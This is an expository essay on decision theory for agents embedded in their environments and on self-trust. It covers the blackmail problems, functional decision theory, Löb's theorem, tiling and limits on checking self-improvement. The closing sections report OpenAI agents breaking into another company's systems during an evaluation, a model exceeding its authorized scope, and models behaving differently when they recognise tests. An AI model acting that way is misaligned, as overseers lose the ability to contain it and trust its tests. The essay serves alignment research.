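In *evidential decision theory*, the arrow stands for ordinary conditional probability, P(o | a). The agent asks how good the news would be that it had taken action a. This probability is undefined if the agent is certain that it won't take a. For example, an agent that knows it is about to take $1 can't calculate what it would get by taking $100 instead.

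A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible but can leave it useless. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent choosing between $1 and $100, with a tiny chance that a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it otherwise would, after which it needs a $1,000 check-up. If the agent believes it nearly always takes $1, it treats taking $100 as a sign of a cosmic ray and expects a net loss of $900. It therefore takes $1, which confirms its belief. An agent that started out believing it nearly always takes $100 would take the $100.

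Other people can exploit this kind of reasoning. In Soares and Fallenstein's *Evidential Blackmail* problem, an agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher learns whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent's actions perfectly from its source code. She sends a message asking for $100 million in only two cases: when there is no scandal and the agent will pay, and when there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. The message explains all this.

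Once the message arrives, paying would mean that there is no scandal and the agent loses $100 million, while refusing would mean that there is one and the agent loses $150 million. An agent that conditions on its act therefore pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. Agents that pay and agents that refuse have very different expected losses.

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
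|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays | Gets the message, loses $100 million | No message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Agent that refuses | No message, loses nothing | Gets the message, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

Even an agent that knows it is going to pay still believes, correctly, that the message would be bad news if it refused. This rules out a common reply from defenders of evidential decision theory, that an agent with enough self-knowledge would stop treating its own act as evidence about other things. The agent would avoid the loss if it conditioned on a whole policy before any message arrived, because it would then be comparing $100.2 million with $0.6 million.

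### Intervening on the act

In *causal decision theory*, the agent asks what its act would cause. Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs gives the most precise version. The agent draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects, removes the arrows that lead into its own action, sets the action to a, and recalculates the probabilities of everything the action affects. The resulting probability of outcome o is written P(o | do(a)).

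This works even for an action the agent is certain not to take. It also gives the right answer in Evidential Blackmail, because the payment has no effect on whether there is a scandal. But the agent needs a graph in which its action is a single node, and an accurate model of a machine would contain many transistors instead. Soares and Fallenstein add that it isn't clear what counts as part of the action if the machine spreads itself across several computers.

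Even with a good graph, the agent can do badly against a copy of itself. Suppose two identical deterministic agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither agent's act causes the other's, so the agent gives its copy some fixed probability p of cooperating:

Cooperating: 2p

Defecting: 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1

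Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so both agents defect and each get 1. Each would get 2 if both cooperated. The calculation includes impossible outcomes, in which identical programs do different things.

Cooperators average more than defectors even when the copy is imperfect, as long as the other player matches the agent's act more than 75% of the time. With a 90% match, cooperators average 1.8 and defectors average 1.2.

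*Newcomb's problem* has the same structure. A predictor who is right 99% of the time puts $1,000,000 in box B if she expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. Box A always contains $1,000. An agent that conditions on its act expects $990,000 from taking box B alone and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes only box B. An agent that intervenes on its act treats the contents as fixed, so it takes both boxes for the extra $1,000 and usually finds box B empty.

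Many decision theorists defend defecting against a copy and taking both boxes, because the agent's choice can't change what the other party has already done. This defence is harder to accept in Soares and Fallenstein's *Counterfactual Blackmail* problem. A researcher can release a computer virus that would cost her and the agent $150 million each, unless the agent pays her $100 million within a day. She will release it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying causes the smaller loss, so an agent that follows causal decision theory pays. The researcher can predict this, so she releases the virus. If she predicted that the agent would refuse, she would not release it, and the agent would lose nothing.

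### Why self-repair is not enough

A causal agent can foresee some of these losses. Suppose it knows that someone is about to copy it and make it play against the copy. It expects to get 1 if it stays as it is and 2 if it first changes itself into an agent that cooperates, so it makes the change. Designers might hope that any capable machine would fix its own decision theory this way, so that they wouldn't have to.

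Soares and Fallenstein show that the repair is incomplete. If the agent gets the same chance to change itself just after it is copied, its choice no longer causes the copy's choice, so it sees no reason to change. Its preferences are the same as before, but it decides differently because it now treats the copy's choice as fixed.

This leaves the agent vulnerable to anyone who already has its original source code. In *Retro Blackmail*, the researcher with the virus obtains the code first, and the agent then gets a chance to make itself refuse all such demands. If it did, the researcher would have foreseen the change and would make no demand. But the agent treats her prediction as independent of what it does now. When it is certain that she has predicted payment, it expects to lose $100 million if it remains able to pay and $150 million if it doesn't, so it would spend up to almost $50 million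 to avoid the change.

Specifying the right preferences doesn't fully specify what a machine will try to achieve. An agent that maximises expected utility can judge changes to itself only by its current account of what would happen, so a flaw in that account may survive every improvement.

### Choosing the output of a function

*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, makes two changes. First, the agent compares whole policies without updating on what it has seen, then follows the best one. In Counterfactual Blackmail, "refuse if the virus appears" is the best policy, so the agent refuses even after the virus has appeared.

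That change alone doesn't solve Retro Blackmail, because the agent would still treat the researcher's prediction as independent of its policy. The second change is to have the agent choose the output of its algorithm instead of a physical act. If that output were different, everything else that computes the same algorithm would be different too, including a copy of the agent or an accurate prediction of it.

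Yudkowsky and Soares develop this idea as *functional decision theory*. They compare the agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, both must show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so we can't sensibly imagine only one of them showing a different answer. If both also happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and replacing one with a green calculator would not change the other's colour. When a functional agent imagines making a different choice, it keeps the connection between outputs of the same calculation and drops coincidental connections like colour.

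Let F be the output of the agent's decision function for its present situation. The theories then compare as follows.

| | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of outcome o | P(o given a) | P(o given do(a)) | P(o given do(F = a)) |
| Against an exact copy | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Newcomb's problem | Takes box B | Takes both boxes | Takes box B |
| Evidential Blackmail | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
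| Counterfactual Blackmail | Pays | Pays | Refuses |

When nothing in the world depends on predictions or copies of the agent, all three usually recommend the same act.

### Supposing something mathematically false

The last column depends on a calculation that nobody has fully defined. If a program outputs "refuse" on some input, it does so by mathematical necessity. Asking what would happen if it output "pay" therefore means asking what would follow from a false mathematical statement. This kind of question is called a *logical counterfactual*.

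In one approach, the agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it searches for a proof that choosing some policy implies that outcome, and it takes the first policy for which it finds one. In Retro Blackmail, the outcomes are losing nothing, $100 million or $150 million. The agent can prove that if its algorithm refuses, the researcher's prediction is also "refuse" and it loses nothing. It can't prove this about paying, so it refuses. The search also finds every copy of the algorithm in the environment without being told where they are.

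This can go wrong because a false statement implies everything. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low", when Low is worth 1, Medium 2 and High 3. We can easily prove that this program doesn't output "Medium", so we can also prove "if it outputs Medium, it gets 3". The search may therefore identify Medium as the program's best option.

An agent avoids this mistake when it uses the search to choose its own policy. If it could prove that it wouldn't choose some policy, it would choose that policy, and the proof would be wrong. But this works only for an agent that runs this particular search, so the method still doesn't define the best decision for agents in general. The method also requires certainty about which outcome each policy leads to, and agents don't have that certainty in most decisions.

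Another approach is to draw a graph like Pearl's that includes mathematical facts as well as physical events. The agent then has to recognise its own algorithm even when it is disguised or written in another programming language. It also has to work out what would change in processes that only partly resemble it, such as a person's rough guess about what it will do. Yudkowsky and Soares say that learning such a graph is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They are somewhat encouraged that mathematicians can reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false.

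In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique based on his referee report for a philosophy journal, Schwarz doubts that this can work. When mathematicians suppose something they know is false, they usually do it to derive a contradiction, and they accept whatever follows. By that standard, if the theory recommended taking both boxes, box B would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. He also asks whether supposing a different output for one problem should change the outputs for others. If it does, the agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

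The comparison with mathematicians seems weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. We can reason about an unproved conjecture because we don't know whether it is true. Logical induction assigns probabilities to such statements, and an agent could use them while it is unsure of its own output. Once it can work out what it will do, the probability of the alternative falls towards zero, and the agent has the same problem as the evidential agent that couldn't imagine taking $100.

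### Which agents end up richer?

Without an accepted definition of "would happen", one could compare the theories by their results, as Yudkowsky and Soares do in their main argument. They argue that functional agents get more of what they want in these problems, and that it would be strange if we wanted to keep the correct theory of rationality from people we love.

Causal decision theorists have traditionally appealed to *dominance* instead. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever box B contains. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this comparison holds the contents fixed, and the theories disagree about whether to do that. If we hold fixed the connection between the act and the prediction, taking one box yields more.

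The same reply raises a problem for their own standard. To say that one agent does better than another "in the same situation", we have to replace the first agent with the second and decide what else changes. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on when we make the replacement.

| When we replace the agent | Takes box B only | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | $990,000 on average | $11,000 on average |
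| After it, with box B full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| After it, with box B empty | $0 | $1,000 |

Schwarz makes a similar point with a blackmail victim who can avoid ruin by paying $1. The blackmailer predicts people's behavior very reliably but not perfectly, and the victim will never be in this position again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. People who are known to refuse may receive fewer demands, but this victim has already received one. Among victims who have received a demand, those who pay do much better.

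The first row seems the right comparison for an engineer who has to build an agent before anyone predicts its behaviour. Schwarz accepts that it makes sense to ask which decision rule the engineer should choose, but he denies that the answer must be functional decision theory. Someone might offer good options to agents that follow causal decision theory and only bad ones to agents that follow functional decision theory.

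Yudkowsky and Soares would call that test unfair, because they consider a problem unfair if it rewards or punishes agents for how they decide rather than for what they do or what others predict they will do. For example, a predictor could reward only agents that always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet, but that wouldn't make alphabetical order a good way to decide. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, because any kind of agent can get the million by predictably taking one box.

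The test removes the most contrived counterexamples, but it doesn't settle the dispute. In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. His father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing even if he is miserable. So if he follows the theory too, he has children, and his life is worse than that of someone in his position who follows causal decision theory.

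Nobody in this story rewards or punishes a way of deciding. If only the son follows causal decision theory, he does better, because he already exists and can avoid the misery. If both father and son follow it, the father has no children, so there is no son to compare. We have to choose between these two comparisons before we can say who does better.

A weaker reasoner can do better than a stronger one even in a fair comparison. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a person and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person knows that the agent can predict her, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. The agent would have done better if it had been unable to predict her, or if she had believed it was unable to.

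Schwarz would rather change what the agent cares about. Suppose two clones are under arrest. Each gets one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. A causal agent that cares only about itself confesses. If it cares about its clone as much as itself, it adds up the two prison terms.

| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
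|---|---|---|
| Agent stays silent | 2 years in total | 10 years in total |
| Agent confesses | 10 years in total | 10 years in total |

Silence is now never worse and sometimes better. Similarly, an agent with enough pride would refuse to pay a blackmailer, and blackmailers would avoid an agent they knew would refuse.

This could be a good way to design an agent for a world like ours, where Schwarz thinks problems like Newcomb's almost never arise. As a definition of a good decision, though, it changes the utility function the definition was supposed to serve. A designer who wants a machine to act on her preferences would have to give it somewhat different ones. A machine that values revenge might also seek it when nobody was trying to predict its behavior.

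### Learning about a world that contains the learner

An agent inside its environment also has trouble forming beliefs about that environment. Soares calls this the problem of *naturalized induction*. Solomonoff's method avoids the problem because it is larger than any environment it considers. A real machine that considers only programs needing less computation than the machine itself must assign zero probability to every world that contains it.

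Soares wanted a score for learners that are part of their environment, comparable to Solomonoff's, and found that each part of the definition raised a new question. The score should be based only on a learner's performance in worlds that contain it, but nobody has a precise account of what it means for a world to contain an algorithm. It is unclear whether a learner should get credit for building a better sensor or for making its surroundings easier to predict. The score should also give more weight to simpler worlds, which requires a way to measure a world's simplicity, whatever kind of object a world turns out to be.

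In 2021, Kosoy proposed an answer to the first question, called *infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Each hypothesis covers both the physical state of the world and the outputs of programs, and like other infra-Bayesian hypotheses, it can leave some details unspecified. A rule called the *bridge transform* then determines which programs the world is running. Roughly, the world runs a program if its physical state carries information about the program's output. For example, a calculator's display carries information about 6288 + 1048, unlike an ordinary stone. The agent can look for its own program in the world the same way. Its utility depends on which programs run and what they output.

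Under this theory, the agent can't consider the world worse for running one more program. Kosoy calls this uncomfortable consequence the monotonicity principle. If a mind is a program, the agent could never prefer that a mind in pain did not exist.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which a group mostly at Google published in November 2025, is closer to AIXI. Its hypotheses are *universes*, which give probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its observations. The agent updates on both by Bayes' rule, so its own action is evidence about which universe it is in. It chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under these conditional probabilities.

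Suppose the agent is about to play against its copy and considers two universes equally likely, one in which both cooperate and one in which both defect. Cooperating would rule out the second universe, so the agent expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates. An agent that updated only on observations would still think its copy had a 1/2 chance of cooperating, so it would expect 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting.

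A preference for simple hypotheses supports this kind of reasoning. A universe with two copies of a 1,000-bit program takes little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while one with two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. The Google group proved that an agent with a simplicity prior over universes always treats its own policy as some information about the rest of the world. Similar agents are likely to exist in practice, for example when several AI systems are built from the same base model.

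The usual convergence theorem for Bayesian agents still holds if the agent gives the true universe nonzero prior probability, and it now also covers the agent's predictions of its own actions. This assumption is unusually hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, so changing the agent's prior can change its behaviour and therefore which universe is the true one. AIXI doesn't meet the assumption because it considers only environments that a program can generate, and no program can generate AIXI's own behaviour.

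The group solved this by constructing a predictor that makes consistent predictions about programs that use the same predictor. They proved that it exists, but like AIXI, it is an ideal that no real machine could run. They also proved that agents that meet the assumption end up close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. Each agent's policy is then nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. Such agents can settle on cooperation where ordinary game theory predicts mutual defection.

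The theory is a form of evidential decision theory. The group chose it partly because it allows this cooperation, and partly because current AI models learn conditional probabilities and can't easily represent causal interventions. They left out functional decision theory because it is hard to formalise for agents that act repeatedly.

The agent must assign every action a nonzero probability after every history, to avoid conditioning on events of probability zero. One way to guarantee this is to include in its list of universes one where everything happens at random. But if the agent takes some action only in that universe, its estimate of the action's consequences comes entirely from random noise. The convergence theorem doesn't correct this estimate, because it covers only the actions the agent actually takes.

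Accurate predictions wouldn't protect the agent from Evidential Blackmail either. The researcher's message is true, so an agent that conditions on its act after reading the message would still pay. The agent also still seems unable to handle the Heating Up game, where it has to choose how long to think. It still chooses one action per turn, and it may already be too hot by the time it has compared its options.

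## Trusting a system whose decisions cannot be checked

Engineers have built many useful machines without a general definition of a good decision, so it isn't obvious that anyone needs one. Soares and Fallenstein think people need one before they can trust a machine more capable than themselves. Their argument has three premises:

1. Designers can test a system only in situations they can set up, and it will meet others once it is in use.
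2. A capable search finds solutions that nobody foresaw, as the genetic algorithm did when it turned circuit tracks into a radio. A system more capable than people could find plans that its designers can't even imagine.
3. Such a system could do catastrophic damage, so a hunch that it will go on behaving well is not enough.

They conclude that people also need an explanation of why the system should behave well outside the tests. That explanation has to include a precise statement of the problem the system is meant to solve and a reason to expect that this system solves it. Researchers can't give the reason until the system exists, but they can already work on the problem statement, which would include a definition of a good decision.

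A system can pass thousands of tests and still fail many times in wide use. A system that fails 1 time in 1,000 has only about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row, so passing them all is good evidence that the failure rate is lower. But at a rate just below 1 in 1,000, the system would still fail nearly 1,000 times in a million uses. This rough calculation also assumes that the tests are like ordinary use, which contradicts the first premise.

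### Chess before Shannon

Soares and Fallenstein compare the present state of AI to chess before anyone knew how a machine could play it. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay arguing that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, couldn't be a pure machine. He reasoned that each step in Charles Babbage's calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, but no move follows necessarily from a chess position.

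In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal way to solve chess, which is to draw a tree of all the ways a game could continue and work backwards from the finished games. A position is winning if some move leads to a position that is losing for the opponent. No computer can search the whole tree, but the description shows what a practical chess program is meant to approximate.

The method is easier to see in a smaller game. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player facing one or two stones can take them all and win. A player facing three loses, because the opponent can take whatever is left. A player facing four or five wins by leaving three. The same reasoning shows that, for larger piles, the winning strategy is always to leave a multiple of three.

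Someone could be sure that a program would win from a pile of a billion stones if they knew it always left a multiple of three, but not if they had only watched it win from piles of up to 100.

The comparison with chess shows what kind of explanation Soares and Fallenstein want, but it is weaker evidence that anyone can find one. Chess already had exact rules, a list of legal moves and an agreed definition of winning. An agent in the real world has none of these, and supplying them is much of what a definition of a good decision would have to do.

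### Judging a smarter successor

People may build a superintelligent machine indirectly, by first building a less capable one that improves itself or designs a successor. The result then depends on how well the first machine evaluates the second.

Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), describe trusting a successor whose decisions cannot be checked as an unusual delegation problem. The first agent decides exactly what its successor will be like, but the successor is much more intelligent. The same problem arises when an agent improves itself, because an agent inside its environment has to treat its future self as another part of that environment.

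An agent can't judge a smarter successor by working out what the successor would do in each situation. If the agent could predict every choice, the successor wouldn't be smarter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the *Vingean principle* in 2013, after Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves.

The first agent therefore has to trust the successor's method without knowing its choices. This is possible in simple cases, such as when a beginner is confident that a grandmaster will beat her even though she can't predict the moves. Soares and Fallenstein think it is much harder in others. Engineers could perhaps verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but an artificial general running a war would have far more freedom to invent strategies.

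The agent may also need to be extremely confident, because small risks add up over many changes. If each of 1,000 changes has a 99.9% chance of preserving the agent's goals, the chance that all of them do is only about 37%. People often use formal logic when they want very high reliability, as with autopilot software, and Soares and Fallenstein thought it was a good place to start here too.

### The Löbian obstacle

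Suppose an agent uses a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules of proof, and takes an action only after T proves that the action is safe. It wants to switch on a successor that follows the same rule. The natural argument has two steps:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true, so whatever the successor does will be safe.

The agent can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. It can't prove the second because of Löb's theorem. For any sentence S, if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S.

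If a system T could prove that all its theorems are true, it could prove "if T proves that deleting the backups is safe, then deleting them is safe". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that deleting the backups is safe, whether or not it is. The same argument works for any other statement, including "1 = 2", so only a system that proves everything can prove that all its theorems are true.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself:

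L: "If T proves L, then S"

Assume that T proves "if T proves S, then S". The argument then goes as follows.

1. Suppose T proves L. T can check its own proofs, so it also proves "T proves L". These two results together give S, so T proves S.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself. It therefore proves "if T proves L, then T proves S".
3. By assumption, T also proves "if T proves S, then S". Joining this to step 2, T proves "if T proves L, then S", which is just L.
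4. Since T proves L, step 1 shows that T proves S.

The problem also affects agents that don't search for proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in the same way once an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on one of these logics. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the contradiction.

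### Partial escapes

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Adding the axiom "whatever T proves is true" to a system T gives a stronger system, and an agent that uses the stronger system can approve a successor that uses T. But that successor can only approve a successor of its own that uses a still weaker system. An agent that starts with ten such layers can approve only ten generations, each able to prove less than the one before.

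Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for ways around this limit. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two of their constructions. Each gives an endless series of agents in which every agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and no agent's proving power falls below a fixed level. The paper calls them clever but notes their "nonstandard flavor".

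It also suggests a simpler arrangement in which the new agent may think but not act. The old agent can then consider the new agent's conclusions one at a time instead of having to approve them all in advance. In a self-modifying machine, this could mean forbidding changes to some parts of the code, but then the machine can never improve those parts.

In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) has the agent prove only that there will be a proof of safety for each of the successor's actions, not that the actions will be safe. The agent therefore doesn't have to go from "T proves it" to "it is true". People who rely on the machine still have to take that step, but they have to trust T anyway if they let the first agent use it. Payor notes that the idea is not new.

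Making trust too easy creates a different problem, which Fallenstein and Soares studied in 2014 and called the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. On Monday, it proves that its Tuesday self will make sure the button gets pressed, so it leaves the job until then. On Tuesday, it reasons the same way about Wednesday. Because it always trusts its next self, it never presses the button. A fixed deadline would prevent this, because the agent couldn't put off the job on the last day.

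### Trust without proof

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but Soares and Fallenstein warned that many related obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Armstrong's observation by studying agents that maximise expected utility.

One agent can be said to trust another if, given the chance to modify it in certain ways, it would not want to. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them always trusts its later selves in this sense, and so has no reason to remove those properties. The name comes from the way tiles repeat across a floor.

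Many ways of deciding don't tile, meaning that an agent using them would choose to change how it decides. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $100, but only if it would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. After heads, an agent that updates on the result sees only a loss of $10 and refuses. Before the toss, it would therefore like to modify itself so that it pays. An updateless agent, which follows the policy that looked best from the start, pays without any modification.

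Demski and colleagues prove three main results about updateless agents.

| How the agent chooses | Main assumption | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A whole policy at once | Results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour | A single calculation makes every choice, so the agent has no separate later decisions to trust |
| One action at a time | As above, and no good policy requires an action that looks bad on its own | The assumption does most of the work |
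| One action at a time, knowing its method but not its future choices | The agent expects its later choices to be as good as the best ones it could name | It has to know how good a choice will be before knowing what the choice is |

The assumption in the second row is needed because separate choices can conflict. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button on two occasions. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other occasion, red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2. It presses red, although it would be better off changing itself into an agent that always presses green.

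The third result comes closest to satisfying the Vingean principle. Suppose that on Monday a robot can hard-wire its response to an event on Tuesday, and that hard-wiring response X is worth 6. The best response it could hard-wire is worth 8, but the robot hasn't worked out which one it is. The proof assumes that the robot expects at least 8 if it leaves the choice to its usual method, so it has no reason to hard-wire anything. If it expected only 5 from its later self, it would hard-wire X.

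Demski and colleagues admit that this assumption is strong, comparing it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The proof also allows only modifications that change a single response and can't lead to further modifications. They think some limit of this kind will remain even in better theorems, because an agent would never see all the consequences of a permanent change to itself and so can't learn from experience whether the change was good.

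A more realistic theorem would have to cover agents with limited computing power, and logical induction is the natural tool for that. But a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, so an agent should not commit itself to whatever looked best according to them. Demski and colleagues list some conditions that might solve this problem, and describe their results as mathematical sketches.

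### Automatic checks on self-improvement

Developers might rely on an automatic check that accepts or rejects each change a system proposes to itself. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no such check can be perfect if it must always finish and a proposal can be any program.

Suppose a program's true score is 1 if it prints 1 on a certain input and 0 otherwise, and the current program scores 0. A proposed replacement runs the check on itself, then prints 0 if the check accepts it and 1 if the check rejects it. The check must therefore either accept a program that is no better or reject one that is. Moser and colleagues prove that the same is true of checks that use chance, even if they may be wrong up to a third of the time.

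The theorem rules out only checks that both never accept a bad change and never miss an improvement. Safe checks are still possible, since one that rejected everything would never accept a bad change. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that for a single proposal their result is close to a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. They add that reliable checks are possible if the score depends only on what a program does within a fixed time and the number of proposals is limited.

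But a change that raises the limited score can lower the true one. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes that all do this. For example, if the check covers only the first hour of a program's work, each change could speed up that hour and damage everything after it.

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) gives a statistical version of the problem. A standard guarantee in machine learning is that, with enough data, a system will perform about as well on new cases from the same source as it did on the data. The paper proves that this guarantee still holds after self-modification only if everything the system could turn itself into has limited *capacity*, which is roughly how complicated a pattern it could fit. The paper proposes accepting a change only if it improves test results by some margin and keeps capacity below a cap. This rule is much easier to apply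 than a proof of safety, but it covers only new cases from the same source, and Soares and Fallenstein were worried about situations unlike the tests.

### Objections and replies

Developers have built very capable AI systems without solving any of these problems. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that people might build superintelligent systems from heuristics that nobody understood, and that causal reasoning, with all its flaws, might be good enough for the purpose. Success at building such systems doesn't refute their argument, which was about what people need in order to trust them, but it does suggest that their hope of having the theory first was too optimistic.

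Another objection is that the theory describes the wrong kind of system. *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that strongly coherent agents, such as expected utility maximisers, don't resemble humans or other animals and are unlikely to emerge from deep learning. If so, most work on their decision theory won't help make real systems safe.

This seems right about the present theorems. The third result of Demski and colleagues, for instance, depends on the agent knowing that it always picks the action with the highest expected utility, and a trained network may not do so. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes the formal results as conditional claims about idealised agents. It describes as an open question how far such requirements hold up when systems based on language models repeatedly revise how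 they improve themselves.

The objection is less convincing against the questions that motivated the theorems. If a language model changes the process that selects its successors, any guarantee about the old process needs to be rechecked, whether or not the model is coherent.

In a discussion of Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), a reader suggested that it would be easier to study systems whose basic learning method stays fixed, because researchers wouldn't need a theory of complete self-modification. Demski replied that if people don't understand the algorithm, they can't rule out that it contains agents that might seek to improve themselves.

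A third objection is that careful testing may be enough. On the page *Abram Demski* from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, Demski replies that empirical findings generalise less well when they are about intelligent agents, because such agents can break a pattern deliberately. A capable agent, unlike a bridge, might behave differently because an engineer is inspecting it. Demski wants researchers to state their assumptions and connect them rigorously to the conclusion that a system is safe. He doesn't demand a proof of absolute safety from no assumptions, which is impossible.

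### What developers offer as grounds for trust

Some developers now accept part of this. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documentation would be a *safety case*, a comprehensive argument from evidence about the risks, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings complex new behaviour.

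The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) lists the main guidelines, which cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. Developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, improve the sandboxes that contain them, keep tamper-proof records of what they do, and monitor them live, with automatic pauses. They should also track whether models recognise that someone is testing them, and set thresholds for blocking those that do. If models behave differently when they recognise a test, the tests don't reliably show how they will behave in use, as Soares and Fallenstein feared.

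OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains how the company combines these protections. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Alignment matters more once a model has more access to the outside world. After OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape.

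OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, whose public release it had planned for October. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. This is a point in favour of testing, because OpenAI did not need a formal theory of good decisions to find a reason to withhold the model. But tests can show that a system is unsafe more easily than they can show that it is safe. A few violations are enough to justify holding a model back, while a model with none might still behave badly in a situation nobody tested.

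A test of authorized scope only partly defines a good decision. It separates permitted actions from forbidden ones but doesn't rank the permitted ones, and someone has to decide what the scope includes. A rule that confined the genetic algorithm to its own circuit board would have permitted the radio. A safety case is broader, but it has to support some claim, such as "this model will not cause serious harm". People can assess evidence for such a claim without formally defining every word in it, as they do in aviation. They have less evidence to use when a model does something unexpected and they have to judge whether it was a mistake or a good plan they don't understand.

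The same gap affects the successors a system builds. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". Research on tiling is an attempt to work out what "safely" would have to mean for self-improvement.

### Who still works on this

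Very few people do this research. In *Seeking Collaborators*, written in late 2024, Demski said that he was the only past tiling researcher he knew of who was still working on it. He was recruiting people through AI Safety Camp, a training programme, and had no funding for the project. He thought others had left partly because many people expected powerful AI too soon for such theoretical work to help. He also expected tiling results to take a long time to produce practical advice that wasn't already obvious.

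Demski himself has given up the approach based on Löb's theorem. He now thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough, and that it is better to prove some safety properties of a whole system than to prove that every action is safe. He still expects related ideas to matter for cooperation between agents.

A few others have since contributed, including Hsia, Rapoport and Payor in 2025. By 2026, Demski was a research scientist at AFFINE and a mentor at MATS. One project he offered at MATS uses two logical inductors. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents progress by AI. According to MATS, the project's question is when one inductor should trust the other.
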